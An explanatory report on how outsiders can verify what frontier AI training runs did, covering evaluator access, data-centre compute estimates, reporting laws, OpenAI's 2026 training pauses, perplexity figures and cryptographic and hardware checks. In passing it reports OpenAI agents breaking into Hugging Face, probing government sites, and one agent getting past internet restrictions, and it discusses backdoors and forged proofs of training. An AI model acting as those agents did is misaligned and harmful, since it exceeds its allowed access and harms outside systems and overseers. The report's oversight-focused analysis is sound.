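The companies' main concern is trade secrets. Details that show how a training method encourages deception may also show a rival how to copy the method. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that such overlaps lead to disputes and redactions. Apollo accepts that OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons, or because sharing it is technically infeasible, provided Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions. This works as long as the gaps are small. If OpenAI withheld the scoring code for a training run, Apollo could disclose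 the omission but still be unable to say whether training rewarded subversion.

Secrecy can also protect the evaluator, because a developer that knows a test's questions can train its model on them, even by accident. In a post cited by MINT Research, three Google DeepMind staff describe an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Embedded evaluators who work on the company's own machines need similar protection for tests they plan to reuse.

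Security is a stronger reason to delay publishing findings than to keep them secret. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and publishing the details before OpenAI had repaired them could have helped an attacker. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A fixed deadline would allow time for repairs without letting slow ones delay a report indefinitely. The evaluators also accept security controls on their own work. Transluce's staff will use OpenAI's devices and premises, and METR published its approach to protecting confidential information in February 2026.

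Evaluators may also carry knowledge from one company to another. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a researcher who has spent months inside one could later take a job at the other. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually stops someone from taking a conflicting job for a while. It can protect independence as well as secrets, since an evaluator who hopes to join OpenAI soon has a reason to judge it leniently. But few people have the skills for this work, and a long ban on working elsewhere would discourage some of them from doing it.

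OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators have begun to write their own. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for evaluators' work, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot. Following the standard doesn't give an evaluator more access, but it helps readers distinguish a report based on six weeks with a few models from one based on a company's full records.

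Transluce will also report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A similar list from Apollo would settle much of the December dispute by showing which models and records Apollo had requested and how OpenAI had responded.

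## What can be learned about a training run from outside

Apollo at least knows that the training run it is examining exists, which someone with no agreement with a developer often can't establish. "Knowing about a training run" covers at least six claims, and evidence for one may be useless for another.

| Claim | What an outsider can establish today without the developer's help |
|---|---|
| The run exists | That the developer probably has enough chips for one |
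| How large it is | A rough upper limit, from the chips and the time available |
| What kind of training it is | Almost nothing |
| What it is meant to produce | Nothing beyond public statements and leaks |
| Whether it has stopped | Almost nothing, as long as the chips have other work |
| How the model behaves | Nothing, until the company releases the model or the model reaches someone else's systems |

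Records on a victim's servers can be evidence about a model that nobody outside the company has seen. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Transluce said in September that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, and that OpenAI had not confirmed this. But such records cover only behaviour that reaches outside systems, and OpenAI now thinks frontier training should have no live internet access. Cutting off access would be safer for everyone else, though it would also remove one of the few ways outsiders have learned about training runs.

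### Estimating size from buildings and chips

Most public evidence about the size of training runs is evidence about data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group finds a site through news reports, company announcements or satellite images, then estimates how much computing it can do. Chips give off so much heat that a modern AI data centre usually has large cooling units on its roof or beside it. Analysts count the units and their fans, and use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat the units can remove, which indicates how much power the computers can use.

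Permits provide a check. A data centre with diesel backup generators normally needs an air quality permit, which gives the number of generators and their capacity. Company statements sometimes help too. To work out which chips are inside, Epoch AI looks at what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. It can then estimate their number:

chips = power for computing / (power per chip × overhead)

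Suppose the cooling equipment suggests 122 megawatts. If the chips are Nvidia H100s, which draw 700 watts each, and the rest of the equipment multiplies that by 1.74 (a factor Epoch AI uses for some servers), the site holds about 100,000 chips. The size of a training run on all of them would be:

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, a 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds) uses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would pass the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

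Each assumption can change the answer a good deal.

| Assumption changed | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| The power estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.4 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ or 4.4 × 10²⁶ |
| The run uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| The run lasts 45 days | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Half the chips serve customers | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| All the chips serve customers | 0 |

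The factor of 1.4 comes from Epoch AI, which thinks its estimates of computing power are within that factor of the true value about 80% of the time. Its estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling at a Google site in Omaha almost exactly matched a permit. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. But it once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which is unrealistic for a building that size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling for another. The method doesn't work for Amazon's standard building because it has no obvious external fans.

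Independent analysts also disagree. Epoch AI found that Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana was the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. The reason for the difference is hard to find out because SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies rather than publishing it. Epoch AI publishes its method, but without details of how to read the satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

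The larger gap is in coverage. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. A developer could therefore use a data centre that nobody had counted, without having tried to hide it.

### Why the building doesn't reveal the work

The same photograph could fit both the first row of the table and the last, in which there is no training run. Epoch AI says that AI data centres may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models. The chips need power and cooling for any of these uses.

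Serving customers can easily keep a site of this size busy. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for each parameter the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and the 100,000 chips in the example could produce around 200 million tokens a second at the same utilisation. An outsider would see a busy data centre but could not tell whether it was serving customers or training a model.

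Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to tell apart from serving customers, because in both the model spends much of its time attempting tasks. A utility's meter would be a better source than a photograph, since it records how much power the site uses. But those readings are normally private, and a high one still wouldn't show what the chips were computing.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often on secret terms, so analysts may know a site's capacity without knowing who uses it or how much they use. A site can also hold several training runs. Estimates based on buildings are therefore poor evidence that any particular run is taking place, though they are good evidence of what a developer could train and, over several years, of how fast that capacity is growing.

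### What developers have to report

EU law fills some of these gaps. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large runs in advance, so they should often be able to give notice before training ends. If a developer waited until the example run crossed the threshold and then took the full two weeks, the run would have reached about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the time the developer gave notice.

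The notice goes to officials, and the law does not require a public announcement that a run has started, paused or resumed. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a research model that never leaves the developer, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, may fall outside the duty to notify.

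The United States briefly had a rule aimed directly at training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with their safety test results, and to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. The example run would have passed the threshold for runs after 29 days, and its cluster is exactly at the threshold for clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His executive order of June 2026 invites developers to submit models but does not require them to report runs.

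California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, but the model reports it requires are due at release, so they are of little use for following a run in progress. Developers must also report certain serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days, but the law exempts those reports from public records requests. Whether the public hears about an incident can depend on a dispute, as with the 80 reported incidents that California cited in its lawsuit.

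Developers cannot safely mislead investors either, although securities law can also discourage disclosure. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic states in its share-sale filing that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". This statement protects Anthropic from investors who might read Amodei's essay as a promise to slow down. It also gives other readers reason not to treat the essay as evidence about Anthropic's training.

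### Employees who report concerns

An employee can know all six things in the first table, so legal protection for employees who speak up matters more here than in most industries. SB 53 protects staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

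If OpenAI announced a pause but secretly kept the run going, a safety researcher who reported the deception to the attorney general would have a good claim to protection, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. An engineer who maintained the chips might not count as a covered employee, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 might not protect either of them if they told a journalist or posted the evidence online.

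The EU's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and in limited circumstances it protects people who go public. But most frontier training happens in the United States, where starting a very large run without telling anyone is not generally illegal, so someone who knew about such a run would generally have no breach to report.

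Legal protection that takes effect only after retaliation is also of limited use, because an employee who wins a case may have spent years without work in a field with only a few large employers. Still, a false claim about a major training run would require many people to keep quiet, and any one of them could report it to an official. That possibility is probably the strongest outside check on such claims at present.

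### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and both announcements were narrower than many readers supposed. Condon wrote that the company had twice "halted development of its models", but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes something more limited for the first pause.

| | Summer pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | First one training run, then other training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models |
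| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | OpenAI's wording leaves room for pre-training |
| When OpenAI announced it | 18 August, without start or end dates for the two weeks | 25 September |
| When training resumed | The largest run began on 28 August | 1 October, which OpenAI disclosed on 23 October |

The summer description covers models "intended for deployment", which leaves out research models like the one that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI separately restricted some of this research immediately after the attack by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then let individual projects resume as they met new security rules, but a significant number were still waiting on 18 August. The slowdown was therefore in some ways broader than a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, though it fell far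 short of a halt to development.

The wording of OpenAI's September pause is harder to interpret. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, all training of those models stopped. If it applies to the whole list, pre-training could have continued, because a model predicting text doesn't use tools. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI later said that it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on 1 October. That statement doesn't mention pre-training, which suggests that pre-training may never have stopped.

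Even the length of the pause is uncertain. An agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September, eleven days before 1 October. OpenAI stopped that agent's run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest, so the wider pause may have been shorter than eleven days.

Satellite images would not have helped an outsider check whether OpenAI had paused, since a building has the same number of cooling units when its chips are idle. The chips also would not have been idle for long. OpenAI was still serving customers, and tbreak pointed out in August that the pause did not affect the company's service in the United Arab Emirates. The company could also have used the spare chips for smaller experiments. In September it used teams of agents to attack its own defences, which also requires computing power.

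An outsider who estimated the run's total size afterwards would not detect the gap either. Taking eleven days out of the 90-day example reduces its total by 12%, about the same as assuming 35% utilisation instead of 40%, and an outsider would rarely know utilisation that precisely.

The public also did not learn that the September pause had ended until three weeks afterwards, when The Straits Times and other outlets reported it on 23 October. Until then, anyone relying on OpenAI's last announcement would have believed that training was still on hold. OpenAI had said it would resume when it had fixed the gap and tested the system further, so it broke no promise by starting again, and it had not promised to tell anyone when it did.

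Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release", tbreak reported. Her criticism is fair when it comes to verification, but the announcements have some value. OpenAI admitted specific failures, including a safety case that wrongly assumed the model could not reach the live internet, and said it would not resume training that model. Hundreds of employees could have contradicted a plain lie about any of this. The more likely danger is that a company makes a true statement about some of its training and the public takes it to cover everything. Announcements would be more useful if the company named the runs or gave them stable labels, said which stages of training had stopped and when, and committed to announcing the restart on the day it happened.

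Records could still help afterward. Checkpoints are normally dated, so embedded evaluators with access to them might find a gap in the dates for the period when OpenAI said it had paused.

### The perplexity figures

On 22 November OpenAI published a different kind of information about its training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each position in a test document, the evaluator records the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

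In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave scores for several base models (models that have only been pre-trained). The test document is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which OpenAI says it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The last column below converts each score into a typical probability (a geometric mean) for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

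| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability for the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began producing "groundbreaking results" in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

These small differences add up over a long text. Across 100 tokens of code, a model at 0.76 gives the actual text about three million times (e¹⁵) the probability that GPT-4 does.

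The figures are evidence that OpenAI's pre-training has improved sharply. Mowshowitz notes that perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, with an unreleased model ahead of GPT-6.2. Satellite images could not have shown this improvement, and perplexity also reflects better training methods, which an estimate of FLOP misses.

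Part of the flat stretch could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the scores may not correct for this. Suppose one tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and another into 900. A model that predicts the whole file equally well either way would score 0.90 with the first and 1.00 with the second. That difference is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, since OpenAI admits it had little held-out data.

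Perplexity also leaves out whatever a model gains after pre-training. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning step by step greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Nearly all the visible progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 came after pre-training, so someone tracking only perplexity would have missed most of it. Google DeepMind researchers point out in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a low score doesn't prove a model's answers are accurate. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the model deceives people or exceeds its instructions.

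Nearly everything else still depends on OpenAI's word, including the scores, the claim that the test code stayed out of training, and the choice of which models to include. Pachocki's explanation of the rapid improvement in 2026 does too. He attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to automation. Microsoft's figure is a partial exception. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said Microsoft had used OpenAI's test data and the same tokenizer, which makes the scores directly comparable. But Microsoft measured its own model and did not confirm OpenAI's results. Its access to the test data was also a special case.

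Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they will not cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. PYMNTS notes that he did not propose a first limit or a date. Such a limit would need a shared test that no developer had trained on. It would probably also need a score per byte of text instead of per token, as Suleyman suggests. Other companies would have to publish their figures too. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should publish its figures, but expects that rules on what it can say after its share sale may prevent this until at least 14 December.

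An evaluator who had the base model and the test data could check one score fairly easily by running the model over a fixed set of documents. The result would confirm how good that checkpoint was, but the developer could have withheld a better one or could resume training the next day. Detecting either would take evidence from the chips themselves or cryptographic records of the run.

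## Technical methods for proving what a training run did

A developer can easily alter its training records afterwards, so it has to commit to them early if it wants outsiders to trust them. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters (always 64 for SHA-256, a widely used hash). Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string.

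If OpenAI had published a hash of its newest checkpoint on the day it paused training in September 2026, an embedded evaluator who saw the checkpoint months later could have recomputed the hash and confirmed that OpenAI had not changed the file. The hash would have revealed nothing about the model to outsiders. Developers can commit to training data in the same way. If a developer hashes each document separately and then hashes the list of hashes, it can later reveal one document without revealing the others.

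A dated hash proves that a file existed by that date, but it doesn't show what other files existed. OpenAI could have published the hash and kept training a copy of the model, and ruling that out requires evidence from the chips.

### Catching a hidden run by sampling chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way for a government to get that evidence from a company or from another country. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) The scheme has four steps:

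1. Each chip runs built-in software that, at random moments, hashes the part of the model in its memory and stores the result. The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in an innocent model just beforehand.
2. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
3. For each hash, the developer supplies a record of the training run that produced it, with the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints. At first it hands over only hashes of these.
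4. Inspectors re-run short segments of the training, from one checkpoint to the next, and compare the results with the record. They use a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the developer's secrets can't leak.

Inspectors need to find only one chip used in a hidden run, so the 3/n rule applies here too. If 1% of a company's chips were used in the run, a random sample of 300 chips would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

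| Share of chips in the hidden run | Chance that 300 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | About 3,000 |
| 1% | 5% | About 300 |
| 5% | Almost zero | About 60 |

A sampled chip also has to hold a snapshot. Shavit assumes each chip saves one every ten days on average, so about 5% of chips would have none after a month. That raises the chance of missing the 1% run only slightly, to 5.7%.

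The scheme works best against very large runs, because they need more chips. Shavit calculates that for a company with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's would take about 24,000 samples a year, while a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take only 60. Catching a 10²⁵ FLOP run anywhere in the world, among ten million chips more powerful than the H100, would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

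These figures hold only if the register is complete. A developer could use chips that inspectors don't know about, or older ones that lack the necessary security features. Companies also use the same chips for other heavy calculations, such as climate modelling, and the software can't reliably distinguish these from training. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that owners let inspectors monitor.

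### Checking the developer's record

The idea of re-running segments comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, which aimed to let developers prove that they had trained a model and not stolen it. A thief might have the finished model but not the checkpoints saved during training, which are hard to reconstruct from the finished model.

Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, showed how to forge the proof. They altered training data so that training on it seemed to lead to whatever checkpoint they chose. By doing this for a series of invented checkpoints, they could produce a valid proof with much less work than an honest one required. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reported further weaknesses.

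A developer hiding its own training run is harder to catch than a thief because it can base its forgery on the real record, and it may be willing to use more computing power for the forgery than it used for the run.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two defences. In one, the developer uses a number derived from a hash of the whole dataset to set both the model's random initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of the data would change the order completely, and nobody knows the weights at a given moment in training until the run reaches it, so a forger can't design data to suit that moment.

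The other defence relies on short-term memory. Just after a model trains on a document, it predicts that document slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. Suppose a model's average loss, a measure of its prediction error, is 3.0 on new text but 2.9 on a document from the latest segment of training. If the gap appeared only after that segment, the model probably trained on the document during it. Checking 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original run.

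Choi and colleagues tried these tests on a small version of GPT-2 and on published models with up to a billion parameters. The tests exposed records that joined two different runs, records with invented checkpoints, and claims to have trained on data that the developer had skipped.

Secret extra data is harder to find, because a checker can't test for documents it doesn't know about. Re-running a segment can reveal them if the checker picks the right one. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments. Re-running three at random would catch a developer who had added data to half of them about 90% of the time, but one who had added data to a single segment only 17% of the time. A large addition also makes the weights change unusually fast, so the checker knows where to look. A small addition may not, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that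 make a model misbehave.

### Runs that do not repeat exactly

Even an honest re-run usually gives a slightly different model, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware. Checkers therefore have to accept a close match, and a dishonest developer can hide a small change within the margin.

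Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the need for an error margin when replaying training. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that does every sum in a fixed order on several kinds of chip, and used it to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can replay any of the roughly 81,000 steps, even on a consumer graphics card, and should get exactly the same numbers. Training took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs, and the software ran at about a fifth of the speed of a well-optimised alternative.

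No single person could realistically replay the whole run, so Gensyn wants many people to check different steps. Someone who checked 1,000 steps at random would have about a 1.2% chance of finding one corrupted step. Missing that step matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few pieces of data can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Gensyn has shown that exact replay is possible for a complete run, though a tiny one by frontier standards. The run used roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming about six operations per parameter for each token. A 90-day run on 100,000 H100s would use about 80,000 times as much compute. Gensyn also published all the data, which no frontier developer is likely to do.

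*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a faster and more private system. It writes a signed record of each update to the model. Each record depends on the one before, so removing or inserting one later breaks the chain. The system also replays a random 1% of the updates during training. For a two-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, this added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory used. In tests on a smaller model, it caught nearly all data changes large enough to poison a model.

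Its main weakness is that the program that signs the records runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma obscure the program's code and assume the trainer can't alter or imitate it. That may be good enough for academics comparing models on a public leaderboard, but a frontier developer with something to hide would have skilled engineers and a strong motive to break the program.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

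A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the trainer's machine. It is a mathematical proof that a computation produced a certain result, and anyone can check it without seeing the secret inputs. A developer could use one to prove that a model with a given hash was trained on data with a given hash, without revealing the model or the data.

The difficulty is the time it takes to generate the proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds to prove one training step, and 31 seconds in a larger configuration. These steps adjusted only a small add-on to an existing model. At 17 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take about two days to prove. A laptop could check the final proof in under a fifth of a second.

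The proof in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) contains a single pass through the model, so the computation needed doesn't grow with the length of the training run. The method works on models about a hundred times larger than the largest handled by the earlier systems in the paper's comparison. But it certifies only the outcome of training, not the individual steps, which matter most to a reviewer who wants to know whether training rewarded deception along the way.

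Opinions differ on how soon full proofs might be practical for frontier models. *OVIG* (2026) describes current proof systems as too resource-intensive and difficult for routine large-scale training, and proposes a less demanding check. Liu and Sharma call most such proof methods too slow, though they cite a June 2026 preprint titled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

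### Evidence from the hardware

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how some current AI chips can already provide evidence of which software they are running. The hardware encrypts data in use, so that the machine's operator can't read it, and signs a measurement of the software loaded at the start. A remote user can trace the signature to the manufacturer and confirm which software is running before sending any secrets.

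Manufacturers designed this feature to protect a customer's data from the company that rents out the chips. But a developer whose training run is being checked may own the chips and have months to work on them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, notes that the system is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip to probe its connections. Shavit expects determined owners to defeat such protections, which is why the 2023 scheme includes physical inspections. A signed report from one chip also doesn't show what the developer is doing on others.

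Another approach is to monitor a data centre's traffic instead of trusting its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that hashes and timestamps everything entering or leaving the data centre. The developer would later have to show that the work it declared accounts for that traffic. The design is still schematic.

Governments could also try to make large hidden runs impractical by limiting the speed of the links between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange their results. Suppose groups of chips have to swap 200 gigabytes, roughly the size of the adjustments to a 100-billion-parameter model, after every update. Over a link that carries one gigabyte a second, each exchange would take 200 seconds, and a run with 100,000 updates would spend about 230 days on exchanges alone.

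*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that such limits are unlikely to work for long, because DeepMind researchers have shown how to train with about a hundredth of the usual communication. That would cut the 230 days in the example to less than two and a half. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists several unanswered practical questions, including how an inspector could confirm remotely that nobody had rewired a group of chips, and how the owner could replace a broken chip without creating a loophole.

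### Why reinforcement learning is harder to check

These methods are easiest to apply to pre-training, where the developer can fix the data in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model creates much of its own training data by attempting tasks, so nobody can hash that data before the run begins. Both Shavit and Choi et al. acknowledge this gap. The developer could hash each batch of attempts as it arrived, but by then it would know the model's current weights and could use them to design false data.

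The work is also spread over many machines. In the run described in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a small group of machines updated the model while a larger group used it to attempt tasks, and the programs that checked the answers could run on a separate cluster. Attempts arrived continuously, and after each update the smaller group sent new weights to the larger one. To replay such a run, an outside reviewer would need to know which attempts went into each update, which version of the model made them and what score each received.

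Part of this is feasible. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that a model gives identical results when the type of chip, the software, the number format and the way the model is divided between chips all stay the same. A checker could therefore confirm that a particular checkpoint produced a particular attempt. But if the model used a web page during the attempt, the checker would have to rely on the developer's copy, because the page may have changed since.

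Chip snapshots wouldn't distinguish reinforcement learning from ordinary use, because they would show which model a chip was running but not whether the model's answers went to a customer or back into training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and use may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Limits on links between machines would also be less effective for reinforcement learning, since machines that only attempt tasks need to exchange much less data than machines that update the model together.

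The methods are therefore weakest for the kind of training that has caused the most concern, as with the model behind the Hugging Face attack. A developer can still commit to its tasks, scoring code and starting checkpoint before a reinforcement learning run. An evaluator such as Apollo could then at least check that the company had not rewritten the scoring code after problems appeared.

### What exists and what is still on paper

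*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. Checkers have to confirm that the training a developer declares happened as described, and that the developer isn't doing undeclared training at known or hidden sites. Most of the methods above help with the first job.

The second requires a company to account for all its chip time. Over 90 days, a company with 100,000 H100s has nine million chip-days to account for. If it can explain all but 2% of them, the remaining 180,000 chip-days could still supply about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, about 20 times what GPT-3 needed. Power readings could help explain how the chips were used, but they would have to be very precise to resolve a 2% gap.

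Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think states could eventually become confident in such a system, but that cheats will probably find ways round the technical layers until much more research and testing is done. Whistleblower programmes are simpler and could start now, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

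| Method | Furthest it has got | Main obstacle at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of data and checkpoints | Ordinary technology | Don't show what the chips did |
| Memory tests and re-running segments | Models of up to a billion parameters | Miss small additions; unsuitable for reinforcement learning |
| Exact replay | One complete run of a 1.6-billion-parameter model | About five times slower; Gensyn's version publishes all the data |
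| Signed records with random replay | A two-billion-parameter model on two GPUs | Relies on a program on the trainer's own machine |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of every step | Small models and add-ons | Cost |
| Signed reports from chips | Available on current hardware | The owner can attack the chip physically |
| Chip snapshots with inspections | Design | Needs new chip software and a register of owners |
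| Network gateway | Design | Nobody has shown that it works on a large cluster |
| Limits on links | Proposal | Training methods that need less communication |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the near term than the table might suggest. They agree that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argue that closer access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. Inspectors could count the chips and check the wiring without waiting for better cryptography. Such inspections would require more political agreement than now exists, and would replace a technical problem with the disputes over access that Apollo and OpenAI are already having.

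The employees' letter in July called for work on tools of this kind. That work should include attempts to break the tools, which Baker and colleagues recommend along with pilot projects. Proof-of-learning, for example, looked sound until other researchers attacked it.

### What a proof would leave open

Even if a developer could prove every step of a training run, the resulting model could still deceive people. If the scoring program accidentally gave high marks for hiding mistakes, a perfect replay would reproduce that error and confirm that the developer had followed its declared process. Baker and colleagues note that a verified limit on computing or a verified test score needs a separate argument that the rule addresses the danger.

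A proof of what a training run did also wouldn't show what the developer intended, since a company that wanted to repair software could train on the same data as one that wanted to attack it.

Narrower claims are more promising. For example, OpenAI says it kept the code for its perplexity test out of training. Liu and Sharma's system can check whether a particular piece of text was in the training data, so an outsider could test that claim rather than rely on OpenAI's assurance. The system would need an honest record of the whole run, and it might miss a paraphrase of the text.

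An embedded evaluator could do an even simpler check with existing technology by recording the hash of the checkpoint it tested and comparing it with the hash of the model on the company's servers after release. If the hashes matched, the evaluator would know that its results applied to the model customers were using. The filters and monitors around the model would need separate hashes, because a company can change them without changing the weights.
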